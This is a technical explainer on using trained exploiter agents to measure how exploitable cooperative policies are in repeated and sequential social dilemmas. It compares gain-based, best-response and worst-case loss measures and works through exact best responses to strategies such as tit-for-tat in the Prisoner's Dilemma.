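# Trained exploiter agents as a measure of how exploitable cooperative policies are

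## Social dilemmas, cooperative policies and the idea of an exploiter

An exploiter is an agent that learns to earn as much reward as it can against another agent that has stopped learning. Researchers have used exploiters mostly to find weaknesses in programs that play competitive games such as poker and StarCraft, but the idea also applies to games in which players can help each other. In these games, an exploiter may learn to take advantage of a policy that has learned to trust its partner, and the amount the trusting policy loses measures how exploitable it is. These agents come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents act in a shared environment and each learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

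### Policies and returns

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent currently observes and, in some designs, what it remembers. After every step the environment gives the agent a numerical reward, which can be negative. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one complete play of the game. Because policies and environments may both involve chance, researchers usually work with the expected return, the average over many plays.

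Most definitions of the return weight early rewards more heavily than late ones. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a default discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away is weighted by about 0.37. The choice of γ matters a good deal for cooperation because a player who cheats gains at once and suffers any retaliation later. With γ = 0.5, a punishment ten steps away is weighted by only about 0.001.

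### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard model of a conflict between private and common interest is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. In a common version the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

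Defecting earns a player more in a single round whatever the partner does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Researchers label the four payoffs T for the temptation to defect (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone (0).

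Leibo and colleagues call a matrix game a social dilemma when R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and the players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear of a partner's defection (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. The condition on 2R ensures that two players earn more by cooperating throughout, which gives each of them 3 a round, than by taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5. Other payoffs can be used. Leibo and colleagues use 4, 3, 1 and 0, while Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) use 0, −1, −2 and −3 in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, which points out that the strategic character of the game stays the same as long as the inequalities hold. However, the number of points a cooperator can lose depends on the payoffs, so losses from differently scaled games are not directly comparable.

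In the repeated version, the same two players meet round after round, and a player's move can depend on what the other did before. Players can therefore reward cooperation and respond to defection, which they cannot do in a single round.

### Sequential social dilemmas

Cooperation is a single choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in real situations it is usually a way of behaving that takes many steps and can vary in degree. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat it as a property of policies. They introduced the term sequential social dilemma for a game played over many steps in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. To test whether a game qualifies, they take one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, let the policies play each other, and enter the average returns in a two-by-two table. The game is a sequential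 social dilemma if the table satisfies the inequalities above.

The Coin Game is a small example of a social dilemma. In the version used in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018), two players move around a 5×5 board where coins in the players' two colours appear from time to time. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The players' combined score is highest when each collects only its own colour, but each is constantly tempted to take the other's coins as well.

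Suppose that ten coins of each colour appear during an episode, and that two players who chase the same coins get half of them each. If both players collect only their own colour, each earns 10 points. If one player chases every coin, it collects its own ten and five of its partner's, for 15 points, while the partner collects five and loses 2 points for each of the five it missed, ending at −5. If both chase every coin, each collects ten coins and loses 10 points for the five of its colour that the other took, for a total of 0. The returns of 15, 10, 0 and −5 satisfy every inequality of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

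A payoff matrix doesn't show how a player defects. In the Coin Game, a player can only move up, down, left or right, and whether it defects depends on where it goes. It can steal every coin in reach, steal only when its partner is far away, or cooperate for 400 steps and then start stealing. Dividing policies into cooperative and defecting ones requires a threshold on some measure of behaviour. For Gathering, a game in which players compete for apples and can knock each other out of play with a beam, Leibo and colleagues counted how often a player used the beam. Many different selfish policies can fall on the defecting side of such a threshold, and a single defecting partner represents only one of them.

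Cleanup extends the dilemma to a group. Players earn 1 point for each apple they pick in a field, but the apples grow back more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water, and at high levels of waste they stop growing. Cleaning the water takes a player away from the apples, so each player does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if everybody stays there nobody earns anything. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a five-player version in which players can fine each other with a beam. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) has a seven-player version in which the beam removes its target from play for 50 steps. To confirm that Cleanup is a dilemma, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to free-ride by taking away their ability to clean, then compared what free-riders and cleaners earned for each possible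 number of cleaners.

### Unconditional and reciprocal cooperation

Cooperative policies can differ in how they respond to defection. An unconditionally cooperative policy cooperates whatever its partner does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it always cooperates, and in the Coin Game it collects only coins of its own colour, even when its partner takes coins of that colour too. A reciprocal policy cooperates with cooperators and withdraws cooperation from defectors. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

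Reciprocity is harder to build in a sequential game because the policy must recognise a defection and remember it. In the Coin Game, the current image does not show who took which coin earlier, and Lerer and Peysakhovich note that agents which see only this image, without memory, cannot maintain cooperation.

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) uses two learned policies, one cooperative and one defecting. At each step the agent simulates the rest of the game twice, once from the action its partner took and once from the action a cooperator would have taken, and records the difference as the partner's gain from cheating. When the accumulated gains pass a threshold, the agent plays the defecting policy until the partner has lost more than it gained, then returns to cooperation. Because the agent judges gains rather than actions, it doesn't punish a partner for taking an unusual route to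 its own coins. A higher threshold better protects the agent against its own estimation errors, but it also lets a partner gain more by cheating before the agent responds.

In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate how cooperative a partner is from its recent behaviour, on a scale from defecting to fully cooperative. Their agent blends a cooperative and a defecting policy to be slightly more cooperative than the estimate. Its protection against exploitation depends on that estimate, so a partner that looked more cooperative than it was would receive more cooperation than it should.

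A reciprocal policy is harder to exploit than an unconditional cooperator, but it can still be exploited. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that in an endless game, a defector would exploit amTFT again each time amTFT returned to cooperation.

### What self-play scores leave out

Developers often train a policy against copies of itself, which is called self-play, and then report how well those copies do together. A high self-play score in a social dilemma shows that the policy can reach mutual cooperation with a partner that behaves exactly as it does. It does not show how the policy will do with unfamiliar partners, as ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrate. The always-defect partner in the table follows a fixed policy of defecting in every round.

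| Policy | Points against a copy of itself | Points against an always-defect partner | Points that partner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 14 |

Self-play cannot distinguish the two policies, because neither copy ever defects and the rule for answering defection is never used. But a defector earns 50 points against one policy and 14 against the other, and 14 is less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating.

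Training makes the problem worse. Lerer and Peysakhovich obtained their cooperative Coin Game policies by rewarding each agent with the sum of both players' points, which, as they observe, amounts to one super-agent controlling both players. Such an agent has no reason to protect one player from the other. As the two copies stop stealing, they also stop encountering partners who steal, so they have no pressure to learn a sensible response. When each copy was instead trained only on its own points, the resulting agents grabbed every coin.

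One remedy is to add outside partners, such as one that moves at random or one that always defects. Both are easy to implement, and the always-defect partner would distinguish the two policies in the table, but each tests only the weakness its designer had in mind. A policy that tolerates theft up to a threshold is vulnerable to a partner that has discovered the threshold, and a designer who does not know where the policy is weak cannot write that partner in advance.

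### Where exploiter testing comes from

Training an exploiter automates the search for a policy's weaknesses. Researchers first freeze the policy's parameters, though the policy may still react to events within an episode, as tit-for-tat does in every round. They then train a second agent, the exploiter, for high reward against it. The training aims for the best response, the policy with the highest expected return against the frozen one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching text, describes training against such a static opponent as the simplest case of learning with others, and contrasts it with opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence how a learning partner will change.

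Computer poker supplied the early model. Researchers could compute exact best responses to programs for the limit form of two-player Texas hold'em, but not for the far larger no-limit form. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced an approximation for no-limit that takes little computation, using the program's strategy and looking one action ahead. The leading programs had finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand of each other. Every program tested lost more to the approximation than the 750 thousandths per hand it would have lost by always folding. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) later replaced the poker-specific shortcuts with an opponent that learns, which is possible because once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-agent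 learning problem.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II system, used exploiters more for training than for measurement. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league in which "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents to expose their flaws, while "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses common to the whole league. Because the main agents kept learning, an exploiter's success against them helped them improve but did not provide a fixed score.

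In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) again trained an adversary against frozen victims, this time simulated robots that had learned by self-play. The adversary trained for less than 3% of the steps the victims had used. In a game where it had to stop a runner, it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It won by falling to the ground in contorted positions that disrupted the runner's policy. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the result.

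All these games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues chose such games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative settings such as driving. For example, a reckless driver can take advantage of a good driver who brakes to avoid a collision. So in a social dilemma, a policy that loses something to an exploiter is not necessarily a bad one. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) expect policies from positive-sum games, where players can gain together, to be easier to exploit than those from zero-sum games, because they may have learned to cooperate in an exploitable way. They did not test this, as their experiments used only zero-sum games.

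Lerer and Peysakhovich had already applied the method to a sequential social dilemma. They held one Coin Game player fixed as a "Teacher", trained a new, selfish "Learner" against it, and proposed the procedure as "an additional metric of the exploitability of a given strategy". The Learner learned to exploit an unconditionally cooperative Teacher and to cooperate with an amTFT Teacher.

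## What it means for a cooperative policy to be exploitable

In the twenty-coin episode of the Coin Game worked out earlier, one player gained 5 points by stealing coins, and its victim lost 15. Either number could measure how exploitable the victim's policy is, and a partner that tried to harm the victim might produce a third number.

### Three quantities

Let π be the tested policy and ρ any policy its partner might follow. The tested policy's expected return is u₁(π, ρ), and the partner's is u₂(π, ρ). Let κ be a partner that always cooperates, and let R₁ be the return that the tested policy's player earns when both players cooperate.

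The exploiter's gain is how much more a partner earns by best-responding to the tested policy than by cooperating with it:

Gain(π) = max_ρ u₂(π, ρ) − u₂(π, κ)

The gain cannot be negative, because the partner can cooperate. If the gain is zero, no partner can earn more than it would by cooperating.

The best-response loss is how much less the tested policy earns against a self-interested best response than under mutual cooperation. If ρ* is a best response, meaning a policy that reaches the maximum in the formula above, then

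BRLoss(π) = R₁ − u₁(π, ρ*)

A best-responding partner maximizes only its own return, and any harm to the tested policy is a side effect. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) evaluates agents in a similar way, by their return against a best-responding opponent.

The worst-case loss replaces the self-interested partner with one that minimises the tested policy's return, whatever this costs the partner:

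WCLoss(π) = R₁ − min_ρ u₁(π, ρ)

The worst-case loss is always at least as large as the best-response loss, because the worst case is taken over a set of partners that includes the best response.

An example shows how all three differ. Suppose a tested policy always cooperates in a one-round game and its partner has four options, the usual two from the Prisoner's Dilemma plus two more.

| Partner's choice | Partner earns | Tested policy earns |
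|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Steal | 5 | 0 |
| Steal and spoil | 5 | −2 |
| Sabotage | −1 | −5 |

The exploiter's gain is 2, because the partner can earn 5 instead of 3. The worst-case loss is 8, because sabotage takes the tested policy from 3 to −5. The best-response loss is 3 if the partner only steals and 5 if it also spoils. Both choices earn the partner the same amount, so the definition allows either value.

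### Why zero-sum games need only one measure

Most work on exploitability concerns two-player zero-sum games, where these distinctions disappear. Such a game has no mutual cooperation to serve as a reference, so researchers use the value of the game, v₁, which is what the first player earns when both play optimally. The second player's value is v₂ = −v₁. Since u₂ = −u₁ for every pair of policies,

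max_ρ u₂(π, ρ) − v₂ = −min_ρ u₁(π, ρ) + v₁ = v₁ − min_ρ u₁(π, ρ)

The left side is the exploiter's gain and the right side is the worst-case loss. The partner that maximises u₂ also minimises u₁, so the best-response loss is the same number. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy that always plays rock earns −1 against a partner that always plays paper. The value of the game is 0, so all three measures equal 1.

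In two-player zero-sum games, exploitability can be measured by the exploiter's gain or the tested policy's loss, since the two are equal. Timbers and colleagues define the best response as the partner policy that minimises the tested policy's value. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) subtracts the exploiter's equilibrium payoff from its best-response payoff. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) takes the drop from each player's equilibrium value to its lowest value against any partner, adds the two drops, and notes that this form applies to two-player zero-sum games.

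The proof needs only that u₁ + u₂ is constant, so that any point one player gains must come from the other. In a social dilemma the total can vary. Write W for u₁ + u₂, and suppose that the tested policy cooperates fully with κ, so that u₁(π, κ) = R₁. Substituting W − u₂ for u₁ in the best-response loss gives

BRLoss(π) = Gain(π) + [W(π, κ) − W(π, ρ*)]

The term in brackets is the amount by which the exploiter reduces the total. In the Coin Game episode, the combined score falls from 20 to 10, so the victim loses 15 points, of which the thief gains 5 and nobody receives the other 10. The worst-case loss also differs from the other two, because a partner can now hurt the tested policy by reducing the total without taking anything for itself.

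Li and Huang (2026) quantify this effect in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, which studies programs that compute a poker strategy in advance and revise it during play. They prove a limit on how much a revision can increase the largest gain any player could get by deviating. The limit includes a "structural tax", which covers possible changes in the players' total payoff and is zero in constant-sum games. In one of their examples, a player chooses between two moves that both give it a payoff of 0, but one lowers the other player's payoff by a point, a loss that a calculation based on the mover's own gain would miss.

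Games vary a lot in how far they are from constant-sum. When Li and Huang added a rake, the casino's cut of each pot, to three-player Kuhn poker, a very small game, a 10% rake produced a tax of at most 8.4% of the largest payoff. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' total payoff ranges from 2 to 6, and the same calculation gives a tax of 4, or 80% of the largest payoff. Zero-sum reasoning is therefore a fair approximation for the poker game but a bad one for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In games with three or more players, such as Cleanup, even a constant total would not be enough to justify this reasoning, because what one player loses may go to a third player rather than to the one who deviated.

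The term "exploitability" has spread from zero-sum games to other games. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) gives the standard general definition, which is the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by changing only its own strategy. This measures how far a pair of policies is from a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain this way. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation has an exploitability of 4, since each player could gain 2 by defecting, and mutual defection has an exploitability of 0. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes exploitability as a deficit against a worst-case adversary, but its formula averages the players' gains from deviating. For mutual cooperation, the formula gives 2, while the worst-case deficit is 3.

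*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) defines exploitability differently, as the average payoff advantage that a pool of adversarial opponents achieves over the agent. This compares two players' scores with each other, whereas the three quantities above compare one player's score with what it could have been. Exploitability figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking their formulas.

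### What a loss is measured from

Both losses defined above start from the mutual-cooperation payoff, R₁. There are at least two other candidates. One is the mutual-defection payoff, which the player earns when neither side cooperates. The other is the security value, the return a player can guarantee itself whatever the other player does:

v₁ = max_π min_ρ u₁(π, ρ)

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's security value is the value of the game, so v₁ denotes both. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee 1 point a round by always defecting, and no policy guarantees more. The security value is therefore 1, the same as the payoff for mutual defection.

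A policy that earns 3 points a round with a cooperative partner and 1 point a round with an exploiter has lost 2 points a round relative to mutual cooperation and nothing relative to either of the other two reference points. If it earned 0 with the exploiter, it would have lost 3 points relative to mutual cooperation and 1 relative to the others. Comparing the policy's payoff with mutual cooperation measures how much it loses by meeting an exploiter instead of a cooperator, while the lower reference points measure how much worse it does than a player who never tries to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich measure safety relative to the mutual-defection payoff, so a policy that notices a defector and quickly stops cooperating can show almost no loss even though cooperation has collapsed.

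The worst-case loss splits neatly at the security value:

WCLoss(π) = [R₁ − v₁] + [v₁ − min_ρ u₁(π, ρ)]

The first bracket depends only on the game, so no policy can reduce it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 2 points a round. The second bracket depends on the policy. It is 0 for a policy that always defects and 1 for a policy that always cooperates. The smallest worst-case loss any policy can have in that game is therefore 2 points a round.

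The mutual-defection payoff and the security value can differ. If mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, it gives each player at least the security value, but it may give much more. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma had an extra sabotage move that left the other player with −5 whatever that player did. The security value would fall to −5, but mutual defection would still give each player 1. Mutual defection gives less than the security value in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In the version used in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a player who swerves gets −1 at worst, while two players who both drive on get −10 each. A cautious player that an aggressive one has pushed down to −1 would therefore appear to be 9 points better off than under mutual defection.

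Readers can convert between standards if a paper reports the raw returns, R₁, the security value v₁ and the mutual-defection payoff. Dividing a loss by R₁ − v₁ removes the arbitrary scale of the payoffs, so a policy driven down to its security value has lost 100% in any game.

### Policies that are hard to exploit and bad at cooperating

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a policy that always defects avoids exploitation in the sense that it never earns less than the security value, but it cannot cooperate even with a copy of itself. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coin Game tournament, the defecting policy had a perfect safety score but averaged 2 points against a copy of itself, compared with 68 for the cooperative policy.

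Measuring loss against the mutual-cooperation payoff doesn't entirely solve the problem. An always-defecting policy then shows a loss of 2 points a round against a best response, but it earns the same 1 point a round with its own copy, so the exploiter hasn't lowered its payoff. The exploiter's gain can also mislead. A partner that cooperates with a constant defector earns 0 a round and can earn 1 by defecting. This counts as a gain of 1, even though the partner is only protecting itself. The derivation above assumed that the tested policy cooperates with cooperators, which researchers have to check.

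Exploitability has to be reported alongside the self-play score, because a policy can be hard to exploit without being cooperative. Aghajohari and colleagues trained agents to do well only against best responses, with no self-play term. In a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to defect first and then copy their partner. In the Coin Game, they learned policies resembling extortion, which take advantage of an opponent's rationality to raise their own return and do not cooperate with themselves. An extortionate policy might have a very small best-response loss, or even a negative one if the opponent concedes enough, so only the self-play score would reveal the problem.

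### Harm without profit, and ties

A partner may also hurt the tested policy while lowering its own score, as the saboteur in the table does when it gives up 4 points to make the policy lose 8. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the definition. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments that mix cooperation and competition, halves one agent's cooperation while the others maintain theirs, and calls the outcome exploitative only if that agent gains and the others lose, so sabotage would not qualify. The exploiter's gain and the best-response loss also exclude sabotage, while the worst-case loss is designed to capture it.

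The audit in *Coopetition-Gym v1* measures the temptation in the game. It feeds fixed levels of cooperation into the environment and doesn't use the trained policies, so its classifications were the same for every learning algorithm. Measuring a policy's exploitability requires running the policy in the game, where it can react.

Ties are a smaller problem, but they can change the reported loss. Stealing and stealing-and-spoiling both earn the partner 5, so both are best responses, and the tested policy loses 3 or 5 depending on which one the partner chooses. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020), which studies opponents that are not perfectly rational, checks the robustness of its strategies in general-sum games against the best response that breaks ties in the strategy's favour. The loss is 3 under that convention and 5 under the pessimistic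 one, which breaks ties against the strategy and so gives the most that a purely self-interested partner could inflict.

A trained exploiter follows neither convention. If two policies earn it the same reward, chance events in training may decide which one it learns, so two exploiters with equal returns can cause the same tested policy different losses. Even a gain of zero does not guarantee a loss of zero, since a harmful policy may earn the partner as much as cooperating does. One way to get the pessimistic figure is to reward the exploiter with u₂ − εu₁, where ε is a very small positive number. With ε = 0.01, the rewards in the table become 5 for stealing, 5.02 for stealing-and-spoiling, and still only −0.95 for sabotage.

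### Self-interested partners or the worst case

Researchers disagree about whether a test should assume a self-interested partner or one that only tries to minimise the tested policy's return. The case for a self-interested partner is that players in a social dilemma can gain by defecting, and a reciprocal policy protects itself by removing that gain. The threat of punishment has no effect on the other kind of partner, because its own return isn't part of its objective. The worst-case loss therefore measures how well a reciprocal policy limits damage after a defection but not how well it deters defection, which is the main reason for building such a policy. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that an agent's outcome against a best response is a reasonable point of comparison in games that mix cooperation and competition. They also hypothesise that an agent trained to do well by this standard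 will learn to retaliate, giving a rational opponent a reason to cooperate.

Lauffer and colleagues add an experimental argument using a version of STORM, a game in which two agents collect red or green coins and each earn a point if they meet and show matching colours. When they trained adversaries to minimise the reward of fixed policies, every policy scored exactly 0 because the adversary collected no coins. The test therefore gave the same score to a policy from ordinary self-play and one from a method meant to make it robust to different partners. In the decomposition above, the security value of this game is 0 and the whole loss is the part that no policy can avoid. Against a different adversary, which they kept from sabotaging the game, the self-play policy scored 0.16 and the robust one 0.84.

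A game's payoffs may not describe what the partner wants. *VISER* (2023) studies games in which the victim knows its own payoffs but not the exploiter's. If the victim plays anything other than a security strategy, some exploiter strategy would leave it with less than its security value, and the victim has no reason to assume the exploiter won't use it. Knowing that the exploiter will play a best response doesn't help, because the victim can't work out that response without the exploiter's payoffs.

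This is a realistic worry even when the partner isn't malicious. Suppose a partner's developers rewarded it for its margin over the other player instead of for its own points. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma tabulated earlier, a constant defector finishes 5 points ahead of tit-for-tat, while a cooperator only draws level with it. This partner therefore prefers to defect, and tit-for-tat gets only 9 points, whereas a partner rewarded for its own points would have had good reason to cooperate. The minimum over all partners covers this case, along with partners that malfunction or are still learning, because it makes no assumptions about them.

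No policy can guarantee more than the security value, which is often low. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee that value by always defecting, so choosing policies by worst-case loss alone would lead to policies that never cooperate.

Lauffer and colleagues propose a test that lies between the two. Their adversary still tries to minimise the victim's reward, but it must be "rational", meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one policy that its partner could have. In zero-sum games the restriction changes nothing, since the most harmful partner is already a best response to the victim. In one of their small mixed-motive games, the row player has two moves and the column player has three, the last of which is sabotage:

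| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

Suppose that the tested policy always plays A. A self-interested partner's best response is C, which gives the tested policy 3 points, its highest possible payoff, so it loses nothing. D would be a sensible choice for a partner that expected B, but it gives the tested policy 0, a loss of 3 points. E is sabotage, which gives the tested policy −1, a loss of 4 points, and is never a best response.

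The middle figure includes partners that are mistaken about the tested policy, which is useful if the partner may have learned different habits elsewhere. In the cooking game Overcooked, Lauffer and colleagues found a rational adversary that cut a self-play policy's score from 240 to 4.6. The self-play policy expected both cooks to move around the kitchen clockwise, and the adversary moved counterclockwise. Since the two cooks share one reward, the adversary lost just as much. This is a failure of coordination, and calling it exploitation would blur the difference between a partner that profits from the tested policy and one that only gets in its way. The restriction also relies on knowing the partner's payoffs, so it doesn't answer the objection in *VISER*.

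Much of the disagreement goes away once each quantity is matched to a question. The exploiter's gain shows whether a self-interested partner has any reason to stop cooperating, so a developer who wants cooperation to last needs it to be close to zero. The best-response loss is how much the tested policy would lose if such a partner did stop. When the partners' interests are known, these two numbers are more informative than the worst-case loss because only they reflect deterrence. The worst-case loss is based on the lowest return the policy can receive from any partner, and it matters most when the partner's interests are unknown. It is best read alongside R₁ − v₁, the part of the loss that comes from the game.

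The choice of measure also determines the exploiter's reward. One training run with reward u₂ gives estimates of both the gain and the best-response loss, but estimating the worst-case loss takes a separate run with reward −u₁.

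## Exact best responses in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a few lines of algebra give the exact best response to a policy with a short memory. These best responses show how much the choice of partner affects the result of a test. In most games nobody can compute the best response, so researchers can only estimate the exploiter's gain and the two losses.

This section uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor γ of 0.96, and multiplies every return by 1 − γ, so a player who earns 3 points in every round has a return of 3. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) uses the same conventions for agents that learn to influence how their opponents learn. Discounting by 0.96 is equivalent to playing a game that has a 4% chance of ending after each round and lasts 25 rounds on average.

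The four strategies to compare are always cooperate, tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats and win-stay-lose-shift. All four cooperate in the first round. Tit-for-two-tats defects only when its partner has defected in both of the last two rounds. Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its previous move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0, so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

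### A decision problem with a few states

A frozen strategy's next move depends only on its memory, and the partner's moves determine what goes into that memory. The partner therefore faces a Markov decision process, in which each action in each state brings a reward and leads to a next state. Against win-stay-lose-shift there are only two states, one where the strategy is about to cooperate and one where it is about to defect.

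| Win-stay-lose-shift is about to | Partner's move | Partner earns | Win-stay-lose-shift earns | Its next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | Defect | 5 | 0 | Defect |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 5 | Defect |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | Cooperate |

The last two rows are unusual because a partner that has defected once must defect a second time to restore cooperation. If it cooperates instead, win-stay-lose-shift earns 5 by defecting and so defects again.

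Let V_C be the highest return the partner can get when win-stay-lose-shift is about to cooperate, and V_D the highest when it is about to defect. The Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, set the value of each state equal to the best available combination of immediate reward and discounted future value:

V_C = max{0.04 × 3 + 0.96 V_C, 0.04 × 5 + 0.96 V_D}

V_D = max{0.04 × 0 + 0.96 V_D, 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 V_C}

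In each line, the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect. We can solve the equations by guessing which option is better in each state, computing the resulting values, and checking the guess. If defecting is better in both states, then V_C = 0.20 + 0.96 V_D and V_D = 0.04 + 0.96 V_C, which gives V_C = 3.041 and V_D = 2.959. Cooperating would give 0.12 + 0.96 × 3.041 = 3.039 in the first state, slightly less than 3.041, and 0.96 × 2.959 = 2.841 in the second, less than 2.959. The guess is therefore correct, and because the equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, always defecting is the best response.

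Defecting every round is barely the best response to win-stay-lose-shift, though. The exploiter earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, for a return of 3.04, which is 0.04 more than the 3.00 it would get by cooperating throughout. Win-stay-lose-shift earns 0 and 1 in alternate rounds, for a return of 0.49, so its best-response loss is 2.51.

### The four strategies compared

The same method works for the other three strategies. Each loss in the table is relative to the mutual-cooperation return of 3.

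| Strategy | Loss to a random partner | Loss to an always-defect partner | Best-response loss | Exploiter's gain | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | Always defect |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.78 | 2.04 | 0 | 0 | Always cooperate |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.15 | 2.08 | 1.53 | 1.02 | Defect and cooperate in turn |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.78 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0.04 | Always defect |

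A random partner cooperates in half of the rounds, regardless of earlier moves. A player facing it averages 1.5 points per round when cooperating and 3 when defecting. If d is the share of rounds in which the strategy defects, with early rounds weighted more heavily as usual, the loss is 1.5 × (1 − d). Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and defects in half of the others, so d is 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48 and the loss is 0.78. Win-stay-lose-shift has the same d, because a random partner's move matches its own half of the time. Tit-for-two-tats cannot defect in the first two rounds and defects in a quarter of the later ones, so d is 0.96² × 0.25 = 0.23 and the loss is 1.15.

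Against an always-defect partner, a strategy earns 0 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects. Tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a return of 0.96. Tit-for-two-tats takes one round longer to respond, so its return is 0.96² = 0.92. Win-stay-lose-shift keeps returning to cooperation, so it earns only 0.49.

The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate. An agent that defects once and then cooperates earns 5 and 0 over two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. Solving the Bellman equations gives a value of 3 when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and 2.88 when it is about to defect. Defecting in those states would give 2.96 and 2.80. If the discount factor γ falls below two thirds, cooperation is no longer the best response, because the later loss is discounted too heavily to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting.

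Tit-for-two-tats has three states, since its next move depends on whether its partner has just defected zero times, once, or at least twice in a row. Under the best response, the partner's values in these states are 4.02, 3.98 and 3.86. The partner should defect in the first state and cooperate in the other two. Defecting in the second state would earn 5 points but lead to the third state, giving a value of 3.91, compared with 3.98 for cooperating. The partner therefore defects every other round, alternating between 5 and 3 points. Tit-for-two-tats alternates between 0 and 3, for a return of 1.47.

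### What each partner can detect

Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift get the same score against a random partner, although against a best response tit-for-tat loses nothing and win-stay-lose-shift loses 2.51 points a round. The random-partner test is uninformative because the loss it measures depends only on how often a strategy defects, not on whether it defects at the right moments. A policy that always defects has a loss of 0 on this test, the best possible result.

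As in the ten-round game, an always-defect partner distinguishes always cooperate from tit-for-tat. It barely distinguishes tit-for-tat from tit-for-two-tats, whose losses are 2.04 and 2.08 respectively, because these two strategies differ in how they respond to a single defection, and a partner that always defects creates that situation only once. A partner that alternates between defection and cooperation creates it repeatedly. Its return is 2.55 against tit-for-tat, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating, and 4.02 against tit-for-two-tats.

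The loss against an always-defect partner can also overstate the danger. Tit-for-tat loses 2.04 to such a partner, but a self-interested partner has no reason to always defect, since it would earn 1.16 instead of the 3 it could earn by cooperating. Against win-stay-lose-shift, always defecting is the best response, so a self-interested partner would cause the loss of 2.51.

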